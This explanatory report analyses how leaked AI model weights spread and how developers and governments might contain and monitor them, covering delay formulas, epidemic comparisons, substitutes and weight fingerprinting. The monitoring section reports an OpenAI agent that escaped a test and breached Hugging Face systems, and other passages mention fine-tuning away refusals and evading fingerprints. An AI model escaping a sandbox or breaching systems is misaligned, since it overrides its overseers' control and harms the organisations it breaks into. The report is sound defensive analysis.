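# Containing leaked AI model weights when their spread is only partly visible

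## Model weights, kinds of leak and who can respond

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models secret, partly to protect an expensive product and partly because a model that helps a biologist or a security engineer can also help someone who wants to do serious harm. A leak is any theft, insider disclosure or accident that puts a copy outside the control of the people authorised to hold it.

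After a leak, the developer and governments can attempt containment, which means trying to slow or end the spread through restrictions that make the weights harder to obtain, pass on or run. These restrictions also burden people who did nothing wrong, and the officials and executives who choose them usually won't know how many copies exist or who has them. Whether containment is worth the burden despite this uncertainty depends a good deal on the kind of leak.

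### Why weights are easy to copy and cheap to run

A language model converts text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the fixed numbers in that calculation, set during training by adjusting them until the outputs are good. Because they are digital data, a copy is identical to the original and runs just as well. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a developer can lose control of its weights while still having them. Developers also have many copies to guard. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that ordinary training puts many instances of the weights on different chips and saves numerous snapshots.

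The files are large but manageable. Barnett puts the top open models, those whose developers publish the weights, at around 1 terabyte (TB). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up roughly 1.4 TB, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. It is that size because its format uses about four bits, or half a byte, for each weight. An ordinary 2 TB drive can hold the model, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in a little over three hours. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, counts size as a help to defenders, because they can more easily notice or block terabytes leaving a company's network. Size helps much less after a leak, once the file is on a machine that nobody watches.

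Making such a file is the expensive part. According to Barnett, a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of what current AI can do, may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) to train, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. A model the size of Kimi K3 may need somewhat more than a few, because the file alone fills eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, although newer chips hold more. Even so, it can run on a handful of servers rather than the data centre needed to train it.

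Training also cost far more than use in RAND's figures for older models. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would cover more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how its calculations fit together. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief can sometimes work it out from the weights.

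A holder is any person, organisation or state that has a copy. Holders can use the model without anyone else supervising them. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned the accounts. It could see the misuse partly because Claude runs on systems that the company oversees, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explained. The company could not see how someone used a leaked copy on private hardware. Sella Nevo, first author of the RAND study, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*) that a holder can also fine-tune away the refusals that developers train into a model. Fine-tuning here means training the model a little further on examples the holder chooses.

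A derivative is a model made by altering leaked weights, for example by fine-tuning them or compressing the file. Its contents differ from the original's, so people who search only for exact copies will miss it.

### What counts as a leak

Officials and journalists describe several kinds of events as theft. These events call for different responses, and some involve no leak.

Moonshot chose to release Kimi K3's weights openly. As with the worst kind of leak, nobody can recall the weights once strangers have downloaded them. But a developer that plans a release can test the model first, filter dangerous material out of its training data and attach a licence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open weights, potentially without any of the mitigations, and add that closed models are on average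 more capable.

In unauthorised use of a hosted model, an outsider runs the model but the weights stay where they are. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that looks for AI servers left open by their owners, then uses the models on them to plan break-ins while the owners pay for the computing. The security company Symantec caught the tool with a decoy server, which logged more than 127,000 outside requests. An owner can end such use by closing the server or cancelling the stolen key, and the attacker does not get a copy of the model. The unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos was also of this kind.

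Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that the method is common and often legitimate, since laboratories use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It also accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using distillation against Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. By July 2026, US officials, including the treasury secretary, were calling the practice "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

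Yet distillation does not transfer a file of weights. It produces a new model with its own weights and some of the original's abilities, and outsiders have trouble judging how many. Transformer acknowledged that the share of Kimi K3's advanced capabilities that came from distillation, rather than its developers' ingenuity, was unknown. Even if a developer could delete every leaked copy of its model, a distilled imitation would remain. That imitation can serve as a substitute, meaning another model that gives a user much the same capability. The better the available substitutes, the less anyone gains by restricting the leaked weights.

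### Four situations after a leak

When a copy really has leaked, the simplest case is a single known holder, such as an engineer whom investigators have identified and who has the weights on a drive at home. Investigators can seize the drive and question the engineer, but they cannot prove that no second copy exists. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem, even for a government that has honestly deleted everything and wants to show it. A suspect has less reason to be candid than such a government.

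In a closed-circle leak, a few holders have copies of the weights and none of the copies is publicly downloadable. Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to stop further spread at this stage, though they would find it extremely difficult to confirm that they had. A group that paid for the weights, or plans to sell access, has a reason to keep them scarce, while an activist or a boastful hacker may want to spread them widely. Breakout is the moment when a closed-circle leak becomes a public download. Any one holder can cause it by uploading the weights, which takes a few hours.

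After breakout, there may be thousands of holders, most of them unidentified. Platforms for sharing code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can remove a model from their own sites, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers. But motivated people can still get a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. At this point, responders can make the weights less convenient to find and run, but they have little hope of getting them back.

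In any of the other situations, the holder could also be a state, which changes the problem. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, includes a scenario in which a foreign state steals the weights of a highly powerful model from an American developer. No court can make a foreign intelligence service return the weights, and the state probably has its own chips. But Nevo thinks a theft might give the attacker years of advantage, and a state would lose part of that advantage by publishing the weights. It may well guard its copy more carefully than the developer did. It could still pass copies to allies or lose them to another thief, and outsiders would struggle to detect either.

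### Who can respond

The developer usually has to act first, because it has the logs, controls the accounts, and may be the only party that knows about the leak. In September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for surveillance equipment found a recording device in an executive conference room. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the company traced the device to an engineer, gradually limited his access to systems and offices, and then coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. Agents arrested him on 9 October, nine days after the device was found.

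OpenAI had taken another course in 2023, when an intruder got into its internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), executives told the staff and the board but neither the public nor the FBI. They didn't tell the public because the intruder had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, since they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right about the intruder, but nobody outside the company could check their guess or help while they kept the matter to themselves.

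Hosting sites can delete copies of leaked weights from their own servers. Cloud companies rent out the multi-chip machines that large models need, so they can close a customer's account if they detect that the customer is running leaked weights. Someone who has the weights and a small cluster in a private building needs neither a hosting site nor a cloud company.

Police and courts can search, seize and arrest, but they need a suspect within reach, and they work much more slowly than a file transfer. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that Google learned in December 2023 that an engineer had uploaded some of its files, and that the FBI arrested him the following March. Prosecutors alleged that he had by then uploaded more than 500 confidential files over roughly a year. The files concerned the data centres where Google trains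 its models and, according to prosecutors, did not include weights, but if they had, the first upload would have been enough to leak them.

Governments have the widest reach because they can sanction companies, control exports of AI chips and put pressure on other governments. Transformer reported that the Trump administration was considering sanctions on companies that distil American models, and itself argued for chip controls. It cited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. A shortage on that scale is a serious obstacle to training, but it would be much less of an obstacle to a holder of leaked weights, who skips the training and could run many copies of the model on 16,000 chips.

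### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time: Meta's Llama in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. The two counts are compatible if "theft" means a break-in, since Meta had given Llama to outside researchers before it appeared online.

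The incidents that came to light at leading American laboratories in the second half of 2026 do not seem to change this. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), a column in Spanish, counts three in about three months. In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI started from OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI usage. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reported that the engineer, arrested in October, faces up to five years in prison if convicted, and that OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights.

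Later that month the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through flaws in other companies' software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers had tried for a few days and failed. The agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic said that the agents did not access source code or weights and that it shut them out the same day. It also said that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, so it does profit from an alarming story.

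Infobae describes each laboratory as two companies, one that guards the model and one that handles salaries and internal messages on ordinary business software, and says the intruders only got into the second. That seems right, but salary lists and internal messages would help someone choose an employee to bribe, and insiders are a plausible route to the weights. Nevo calculates that if 50 employees have full read access and each is 98% certain not to leak, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of a leak. The 98% is only illustrative, and the calculation treats the employees' decisions as independent, but small doubts about many people do add up quickly.

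The absence of known thefts is decent evidence that nobody has publicly offered a stolen frontier model, but it reveals little about what intelligence services hold. Newspapers did not report the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI until more than a year later. Nevo recounts that in the SolarWinds attack, which investigators believe Russian foreign intelligence sponsored, the intruders had undetected access to organisations including Microsoft and the Pentagon for an estimated 14 months. A state that had secretly copied a frontier model would have no reason to announce it, and the developer might not know about the theft.

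### The argument for containment

Because there have been so few cases, the argument for containment rests more on reasoning than on experience. It needs all six of its premises to be true. Someone who gives each a 90% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion only a 53% chance, or 26% if each premise gets 80%. These figures are probably too low, because the premises are partly matters of degree and tend to hold or fail together. For instance, a small closed circle makes the first three more likely at once. Still, a person can find every premise plausible and doubt the policy, because small doubts about each premise add up.

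1. The spread can still be slowed. What containment buys is delay, the extra time before a given actor can use the leaked capability, and there is none to be had for an actor who already has a copy or a good substitute.
2. Monitors see enough of the spread. They need not find every copy, but they do need a fair idea of whether they face a closed circle or a file that is already public.
3. Restrictions reach the places where holders keep and run copies, including private machines and foreign data centres.
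4. Restrictions delay the people likely to do harm. A measure that stops hobbyists and researchers fails here even if it cuts downloads sharply.
5. Someone uses the time gained, for example to repair software that the model could help criminals attack.
6. The cost is smaller than the gain, and the cost includes what restrictions take from people and countries that had no part in the leak.

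## How much delay a restriction can buy

The first premise of the argument for containment is that responders can still slow the spread. The time they gain depends heavily on how fast the copies are multiplying. It depends much less than one might expect on how thorough the restriction is.

### Removing copies and blocking transfers

Suppose that the number of copies grows at a constant rate r, so that N copies become N × e^(rt) after a time t. Responders then delete a fraction f of them in a single sweep. That leaves N × (1 − f) copies, which go on multiplying at the same rate, and the count is back at N once e^(rt) = 1/(1 − f). Solving for t gives the delay:

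delay = ln(1/(1 − f)) / r

Every later milestone slips by the same amount, whether it is a thousand copies or a million.

Blocking transfers into a new country has much the same effect. If holders elsewhere send copies in at a rate proportional to their number, and the country stops 90% of the attempts, the inflow returns to its old level only when the number of holders outside has grown tenfold, which again takes ln(10)/r.

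The formula is easier to use if delay is measured in doubling times. The number of copies doubles every ln(2)/r, so removing half of them delays the spread by one doubling time, removing 90% by about 3.3 and removing 99% by about 6.6. The table shows these delays for two illustrative speeds. Copies of a popular public download might double every 12 hours in the first days, and copies of a file that a few people pass along by hand might double every 60 days, but nobody has measured either speed for leaked frontier weights.

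| Share removed or blocked | Doublings lost | Delay if copies double every 12 hours | Delay if copies double every 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours | 60 days |
| 90% | 3.3 | 40 hours | 199 days |
| 99% | 6.6 | 80 hours | 399 days |

Removing 99% of the copies instead of 90% only doubles the delay, and it probably takes far more work because the last copies are the hardest to find. If the number of copies doubles every 12 hours, a week of deliberation allows 14 doublings, and responders would then have to remove 99.994% of the copies to get back to where they started.

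The fraction f has to be calculated over all copies and routes, including those responders can't see. If half of all transfers go through unmonitored channels, blocking 99% of the rest stops only 49.5% of the total, which delays the spread by about one doubling.

### Slowing the growth itself

A measure that keeps slowing the spread can delay it longer than a single sweep. Ten copies take about ten doublings to become 10,000, so halving the growth rate r extends the time needed from 5 days to 10 at the fast speed, and from about 20 months to 40 at the slow one. In general, halving r causes a longer delay than a one-off removal of 90% of copies for any milestone more than ten times the current count, and the difference grows as the milestone gets higher.

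Repeated sweeps also slow growth. To hold the number of copies steady, responders would have to delete 75% of them every day at the fast speed, which looks hopeless, but only about 1.2% a day at the slow speed.

Restrictions do better still, and containment is perhaps most promising, when the number of holders isn't growing at all. Suppose a closed group of five holders mostly keep the weights to themselves but together would let a copy out once every 100 days on average. If responders prevent 90% of those escapes, the average wait for the next one rises to 1,000 days. The delay formula doesn't apply here because there is no growing group of holders to make up for the blocked attempts.

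### When only a few copies exist

Smooth exponential growth poorly describes the spread of three or five copies, because a single arrest or sale can substantially change the outcome. A birth-death model, a standard tool for small populations, treats each transfer and each removal as a chance event. Suppose a holder passes a copy on once every 30 days on average, and responders remove any given copy after 45 days on average. There are then three transfers for every two removals, so the next event for a copy is a transfer with probability 3/5 and a removal with probability 2/5.

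Let q be the chance that the spread from one copy eventually dies out. Either the removal comes first, or a transfer comes first and leaves two copies, both of whose lines must then die out, which has probability q². So

q = 2/5 + (3/5)q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 2/3, and the smaller one is correct whenever transfers outpace removals. A leak that starts from one copy therefore has a two-thirds chance of dying out, even though the average number of copies doubles about every 62 days. A leak that starts from five copies dies out only if all five copies' lines do, which has a chance of (2/3)^5, or about 13%. For ten copies, the chance is less than 2%.

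Acting early gives the best chance of ending the spread in this model, but once there are five copies, slowing transfers can help more than finding one of them. Finding one raises the chance of ending the spread only from 13% to 20%, while slowing transfers from once in 30 days to once in 40 raises it to 55%. If transfers become rarer than removals, the spread is certain to die out eventually. However, the model ignores breakout, in which a copy becomes a public download. If this happens to each copy at an average rate of once in 300 days, and transfers still happen once in 30 days, the chance that the spread dies out before any breakout falls to 55% starting from one copy and 5% starting from five. The model also treats holders as independent, whereas an arrest might lead the police to other holders or frighten one of them into uploading the file.

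The model of spread fails if there is a holder whom responders can never find. That holder's copy has a removal rate of zero, so its line can't die out, however fast responders remove the others. Suppose such a holder passes on a copy once every 30 days, the recipients do the same, and responders remove each recipient's copy after 15 days on average. There will then be about one findable copy in circulation at any time, indefinitely, and responders will have to keep removing copies to hold the spread at that level. It follows from Barnett's point about verifying deletion that nobody can prove there is no hidden holder, so it seems best to read the 67% and the 13% as upper bounds.

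### What travel restrictions did to epidemics

Epidemiologists have studied the same question for travel restrictions. Cooper, Pitman and colleagues (2006) simulated the worldwide spread of influenza in *Delaying the International Spread of Pandemic Influenza* and found that limits on air travel would usually do little to delay it unless nearly all flights stopped very quickly.

*Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, a 2020 review, includes a simulation that comes close to testing the formula. Each infected person initially infects 1.8 others, and the restrictions begin 20 days after the first case. Cutting travel by 80%, 90% and 99% delayed the export of cases by an average of 5.3, 11.7 and 131.7 days, respectively. Under the formula, a 99% cut should cause exactly twice the delay of a 90% cut, or about 23 days. The simulated delay is much longer,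 probably because epidemics eventually stop growing. With 99% of travel gone, the first export comes so late that the outbreak at home may already have peaked, after which the number of infected people no longer grows to offset the cancelled trips.

The review's one observational study also found more delay than the formula predicts. A 27% fall in international flights coincided with a two-week delay in the peak of influenza deaths, but for a virus that doubles within a week, the formula predicts a delay of about three days at most. Either the formula leaves something out or something besides the number of flights also changed.

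The Wuhan travel ban of 23 January 2020 is better documented. *The effect of travel restrictions* (Chinazzi et al., 2020) modelled the coronavirus epidemic with and without the ban, using Baidu data on population movements. The ban made no noticeable difference within Wuhan and delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by about three days. By 31 January it had reduced infections outside the city by close to 10%, with local reductions ranging from 1% to 58%.

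Infections were doubling every four to five days. At that rate, the formula gives a delay of five to six days for a 58% reduction, which agrees with the top of the range that Chinazzi and colleagues give. But a 10% reduction gives a delay of less than a day, and a three-day delay would need a reduction of between a third and two fifths. The reduction may still have been growing on 31 January, when the ban was only eight days old.

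The ban delayed the spread so little because the virus had already left Wuhan. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that there were about 7,500 infections in the rest of mainland China the day before, although the figure could plausibly have been half or twice that. Those infections kept multiplying whether or not anyone else left Wuhan. According to *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review of the early modelling, 130 Chinese cities had a more than 50% chance of having received a case from Wuhan in the three weeks before the ban. Cities that imposed their own bans before detecting a case later had fewer cases than cities that waited. Places further from the outbreak gained more time. In one model the review covers, restrictions on travel from China delayed the virus's arrival by up to 11 days in Africa and 9 in South America.

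Tian and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, likewise concluded that the Wuhan restrictions came too late to keep the virus out of 262 cities, which it reached within 28 days. But they estimated that other measures, such as closing public transport and entertainment venues and banning gatherings, together prevented hundreds of thousands of infections. These measures reduced the growth rate within each city, so it makes sense that they achieved more than restrictions that only partly blocked travel between cities.

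Partial barriers did no better against the 2009 influenza pandemic. Air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40%, according to *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread*, but the virus still reached pandemic scale in a short time. A 40% cut delays spread by only about three quarters of the time cases take to double. *Lessons from past pandemics* describes a model for Hong Kong in which stopping 99% of air travel from infected regions delayed the peak by up to two weeks. Also restricting land travel from mainland China raised the delay to about three and a half weeks, so leaving a single route open can shorten the delay considerably.

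### Where the comparison with files fails

Unlike people with influenza, who recover and stop passing it on, holders of leaked weights keep their copies until they delete them or someone takes them away. Responders therefore can't wait for the spread to end on its own. For the same reason, the very long delay from a 99% cut in travel is a poor guide to what blocking 99% of transfers would achieve, except where the group of holders has stopped growing.

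A leaked file can cross a border by many routes, whereas a virus travels with people, who mostly pass through a limited number of airports and stations. One uploader can also supply thousands of people in a day. So much depends on whether one particular person uploads the file that the average growth rate may be nearly useless as a forecast.

Unlike a virus, people who hold the weights can plan around a restriction. If each website has a 90% chance of blocking an upload, a holder who tries ten sites has a 65% chance of getting the file onto at least one of them. Against holders that persistent, the restriction is only 35% effective and delays spread by about 0.6 of a doubling time. Holders' ability to choose can also help responders, since fear of prosecution may discourage a holder from sharing at all.

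Unlike the harm from an epidemic, which grows roughly with the number of infections, the harm from a leak may come from one capable holder. Many other holders will be unable to use the file. Kimi K3, for example, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the makers of vLLM, a program for running models (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, 2026). The delay that matters is therefore the delay for particular actors, and counting copies gives only a rough idea of it.

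### The ceiling set by substitutes

Any restriction delays an actor only until the first adequate substitute arrives. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a simple model of this wait, in which a substitute can come by several routes, including a rival's release, distillation and independent development. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any month, the rates add up. For example, two routes that would take 12 and 6 months on average alone would take 4 months on average together.

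For most actors the easiest route is an openly released model, and several groups have measured how far these trail the best closed ones. *Open-weight models*, a list of studies by the research group Epoch AI, includes an estimate of around three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag for the year so far at four months, using an index that combines many tests. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months in September from data on the length of tasks models can complete.

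The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found larger gaps. In May, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from China, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a statistical model that treats AI models like students taking an exam, and estimated their ability and the difficulty of the questions together. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December.

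Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models two months older. CAISI found the eight-month gap with a set that included unpublished tests, which developers can't tune their models to. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, also reports a larger gap on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). The shorter estimates may therefore make substitutes look better than they are.

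The gap also depends on which capability worries the responders. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the model beat the best American models in one comparison of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how this upset policymakers who had taken comfort in a lead of 6 to 12 months. But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* showed it well behind at breaking into software. Given 41 known flaws in the Chrome engine that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models managed it for 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 might therefore have been an adequate substitute for a leaked model as good as that month's best in web design, but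 a poor one in criminal hacking.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap between open and closed models on general cyber work at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, and it declined to predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models had made in April. One of those jumps came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected defenders. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's newest open model also had strong abilities to build complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an outside estimate is close to theirs. In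 an October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cyber work and put it level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier.

About five months after Anthropic announced a model whose weights, as far as anyone knows, never leaked, the public could download GLM-5.3, a roughly comparable model. If the weights had leaked in April, even perfect containment would have delayed a hacker who was content with GLM-5.3 by little more than five months.

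The published gaps run from the release of a closed model to the release of an open one, so responders to a leak should subtract the time that has passed since the closed model's release. If a model leaks three months after its release and the gap is five months, the maximum delay is two months. The maximum is longer if the model leaks before release, and it may be much longer for a model that the developer has kept for internal use. CAISI compared only publicly released models, so its eight-month figure is weak evidence about what a thief could take from inside a laboratory.

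The maximum delay can change while containment is under way. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, puts China's best models about six and a half months behind America's. Although this is a gap between countries, many of the leading open models are Chinese, so anything that slows Chinese developers is likely to postpone substitutes too. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months. The delay could also shrink. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, which lets more developers build a substitute.

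The possible arrival of a substitute limits the useful delay most when the leaked weights spread slowly. Suppose an actor would otherwise get the weights at once, and a substitute takes five months to arrive on average. If copies double every 60 days, a 90% block delays access by six and a half months if no substitute arrives first. One often will, so the average useful delay in Commey's model is about 3.6 months. A 99% block lets through a tenth as many copies and raises the delay without a substitute to 13 months, but the average useful delay rises by only one month, to about 4.6. If copies double every 12 hours, the same 99% block delays access by 80 hours, which is so short that a substitute is unlikely to arrive first.

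## What monitoring can and cannot show

The argument for containment also depends on monitors seeing enough of the spread to tell whether the weights are shared only within a closed group or are publicly available. Monitors rely on sightings, which are confirmed observations of a leaked copy or derivative outside authorised control. Someone has to notice a suspicious file, server or attack and then show that it involves the leaked weights, and either step can fail.

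### Where sightings come from

Model-hosting sites are the easiest place to look for leaked weights because they are public and searchable. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million, which one person can search. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* describes a security researcher who scanned more than three million and found malware in five models whose uploaders called them uncensored. Finding a leaked model is harder, because more than 60% of the models on the site have no record of what they derive from, so the page of a renamed derivative may contain nothing that links it to the original.

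File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent pass pieces of a file between downloaders' computers. Anyone who joins a public download can see the internet addresses of many others, which gives a rough count of how many people are taking part at that moment. This count misses people who have finished and left but still have the file, and monitors can't join an exchange they don't know about.

Cloud companies know who pays for a machine, how many chips it has and how much data moves in and out. A customer who uploads a terabyte and rents eighteen large chips may be running a leaked model, but a customer lawfully running Kimi K3 looks much the same. To tell the two apart, the company would have to inspect what its customers are running, and many of them pay for a service that promises not to do this.

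Intelligence agencies can use informants or intercepted messages to find holders of the weights whom nobody else can find. However, they mostly learn about people they already watch, and they may keep a discovery secret to protect its source. The developer and the hosting sites would then have a lower count of known holders than the government.

Companies can report an attack, but they often can't tell which model the attacker used. simonw's blog post *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* describes a case from July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had breached some of its systems and that it did not yet know which model was involved. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own and had escaped from a test. OpenAI had records of the test and a reason to come forward. Someone running leaked weights would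 have no reason to come forward, and the model's developer would have no records to check.

All these sources miss a holder who gets the file privately and runs it on a disconnected machine. The holder may still leave indirect traces, such as an order for chips or an attack that seems too skilful for the attacker, but neither identifies the model. A careful criminal group or a foreign state would probably use the weights this way, so the holders of greatest concern are likely to be the hardest to monitor.

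### What a scan of the internet finds

The largest published counts of privately run models come from scans for Ollama, free software for running models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, so a scanner can find it only if the owner has changed a setting that opens it to the internet, often by mistake.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% were in China. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once, while about 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the activity. Some of the hosts seen once may be the same home computers under new internet addresses.

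A single-day count is much lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts on one day that September, more than half of them in one Amazon network. Most of the Amazon hosts offered 49 or more services, so many that Censys concluded they were probably decoys for attracting hackers. Leaving out hosts with more than 45 services reduced the count to about 10,600. Both 175,000 and about 10,000 are therefore reasonable counts of open Ollama servers, depending on the period and the filter.

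Very few of these servers run anything as large as a frontier model. In the Censys count, 0.07% of the running models took up 500 gigabytes or more. If each of the 10,600 servers ran one model, that would be about seven models, few enough for monitors to examine individually. Size is a useful first filter, although it can miss large models that have been compressed.

Finding a server doesn't always reveal whose it is. SentinelLABS could not determine what type of network 16% to 19% of hosts were on, depending on the method. Many others were on home connections, where no cloud company can shut them down.

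Scans are more likely to find cracked copies of the hacking tool Cobalt Strike than leaked models, because Cobalt Strike servers must be reachable from the internet to control victims' computers, while model servers don't need to be. The count of 175,000 hosts is therefore a poor guide to how many people run models privately, and finding no leaked copy among those hosts is weak evidence that none exists.

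### Comparing weights

Monitors who obtain a suspect file can compare it with the original. The simplest method is to compare the files' hashes, which are short codes computed from each file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, but any change to the weights changes the hash, as *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out.

Methods that can also recognise derivatives rely on the fact that fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly. Write the corresponding weights of two models as two long lists of numbers, a and b. Their cosine similarity is

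(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Independently trained models begin from different random numbers, so they usually score near 0 even if they give similar answers.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, estimates how closely two models' weights match by comparing samples. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, always from the same positions, so samples from any two models of the same shape line up. A copy of the open model Mistral-7B, compressed to about four bits per weight, scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model.

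The tool combines this score with three other comparisons. It made no errors in a test with 13 related pairs and 107 unrelated ones, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it is accurate enough to search a whole hosting site. A tool that raises false alarms on 2.7% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 107 comparisons, but it would raise nearly 80,000 across 2.9 million repositories. Checking each model's size and number of layers first would rule out most of these candidates.

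Thakur and Khoury remove one cause of misleading similarity. Most language models are stacks of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. Multiplying the weight matrices within a block gives a single matrix M with d rows and d columns. Training tends to give M a component proportional to the identity matrix I, whichever model it belongs to. They subtract that component,

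R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

where tr(M) is the sum of the entries on M's diagonal. They then compare the remainders R of matching blocks by cosine similarity and average the results. In small language models, the subtraction cut the similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The resulting score ranked every derivative above every unrelated model, including models distilled from the original.

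Their rule calls a suspect model related to the original only if it scores higher against the original than any of n independently trained models do. If the suspect was also trained independently and is comparable to those models, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1). Their test on public models used seven independent models, which guarantees only that this chance is at most one in eight. Getting the limit down to 1% would take 99, and there are probably not 99 independently trained models with the same shape as any frontier model. The actual false-alarm rate may be far lower than the limit, but investigators would have to argue for that separately.

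Extensive fine-tuning can make a model harder to match to its original. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports clear drops in two weight-based scores for some fine-tuned models, although its own method's score stayed close to 1 for all of them. modelDNA found no match for one genuine derivative that its makers had restructured. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that determined evasion can defeat fingerprints that researchers had thought robust. Developers can also add a marker to the weights before any leak, but Thakur and Khoury cite a survey in which no such scheme reliably survived both fine-tuning and the removal of some weights.

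If the weights do match, investigators may want to know which of two files came first, for example to trace how a copy spread. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to work this out. The changes from a parent model to its offspring point in largely unrelated directions, while the changes from one offspring to its parent and to a sibling are more alike because both include undoing the same fine-tuning. The method identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions across 176 models.

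All of these comparisons require access to the original weights. Only the developer of a closed model has that access, so the developer must test suspect files itself or give monitors a fingerprint to test against.

### Comparing behaviour

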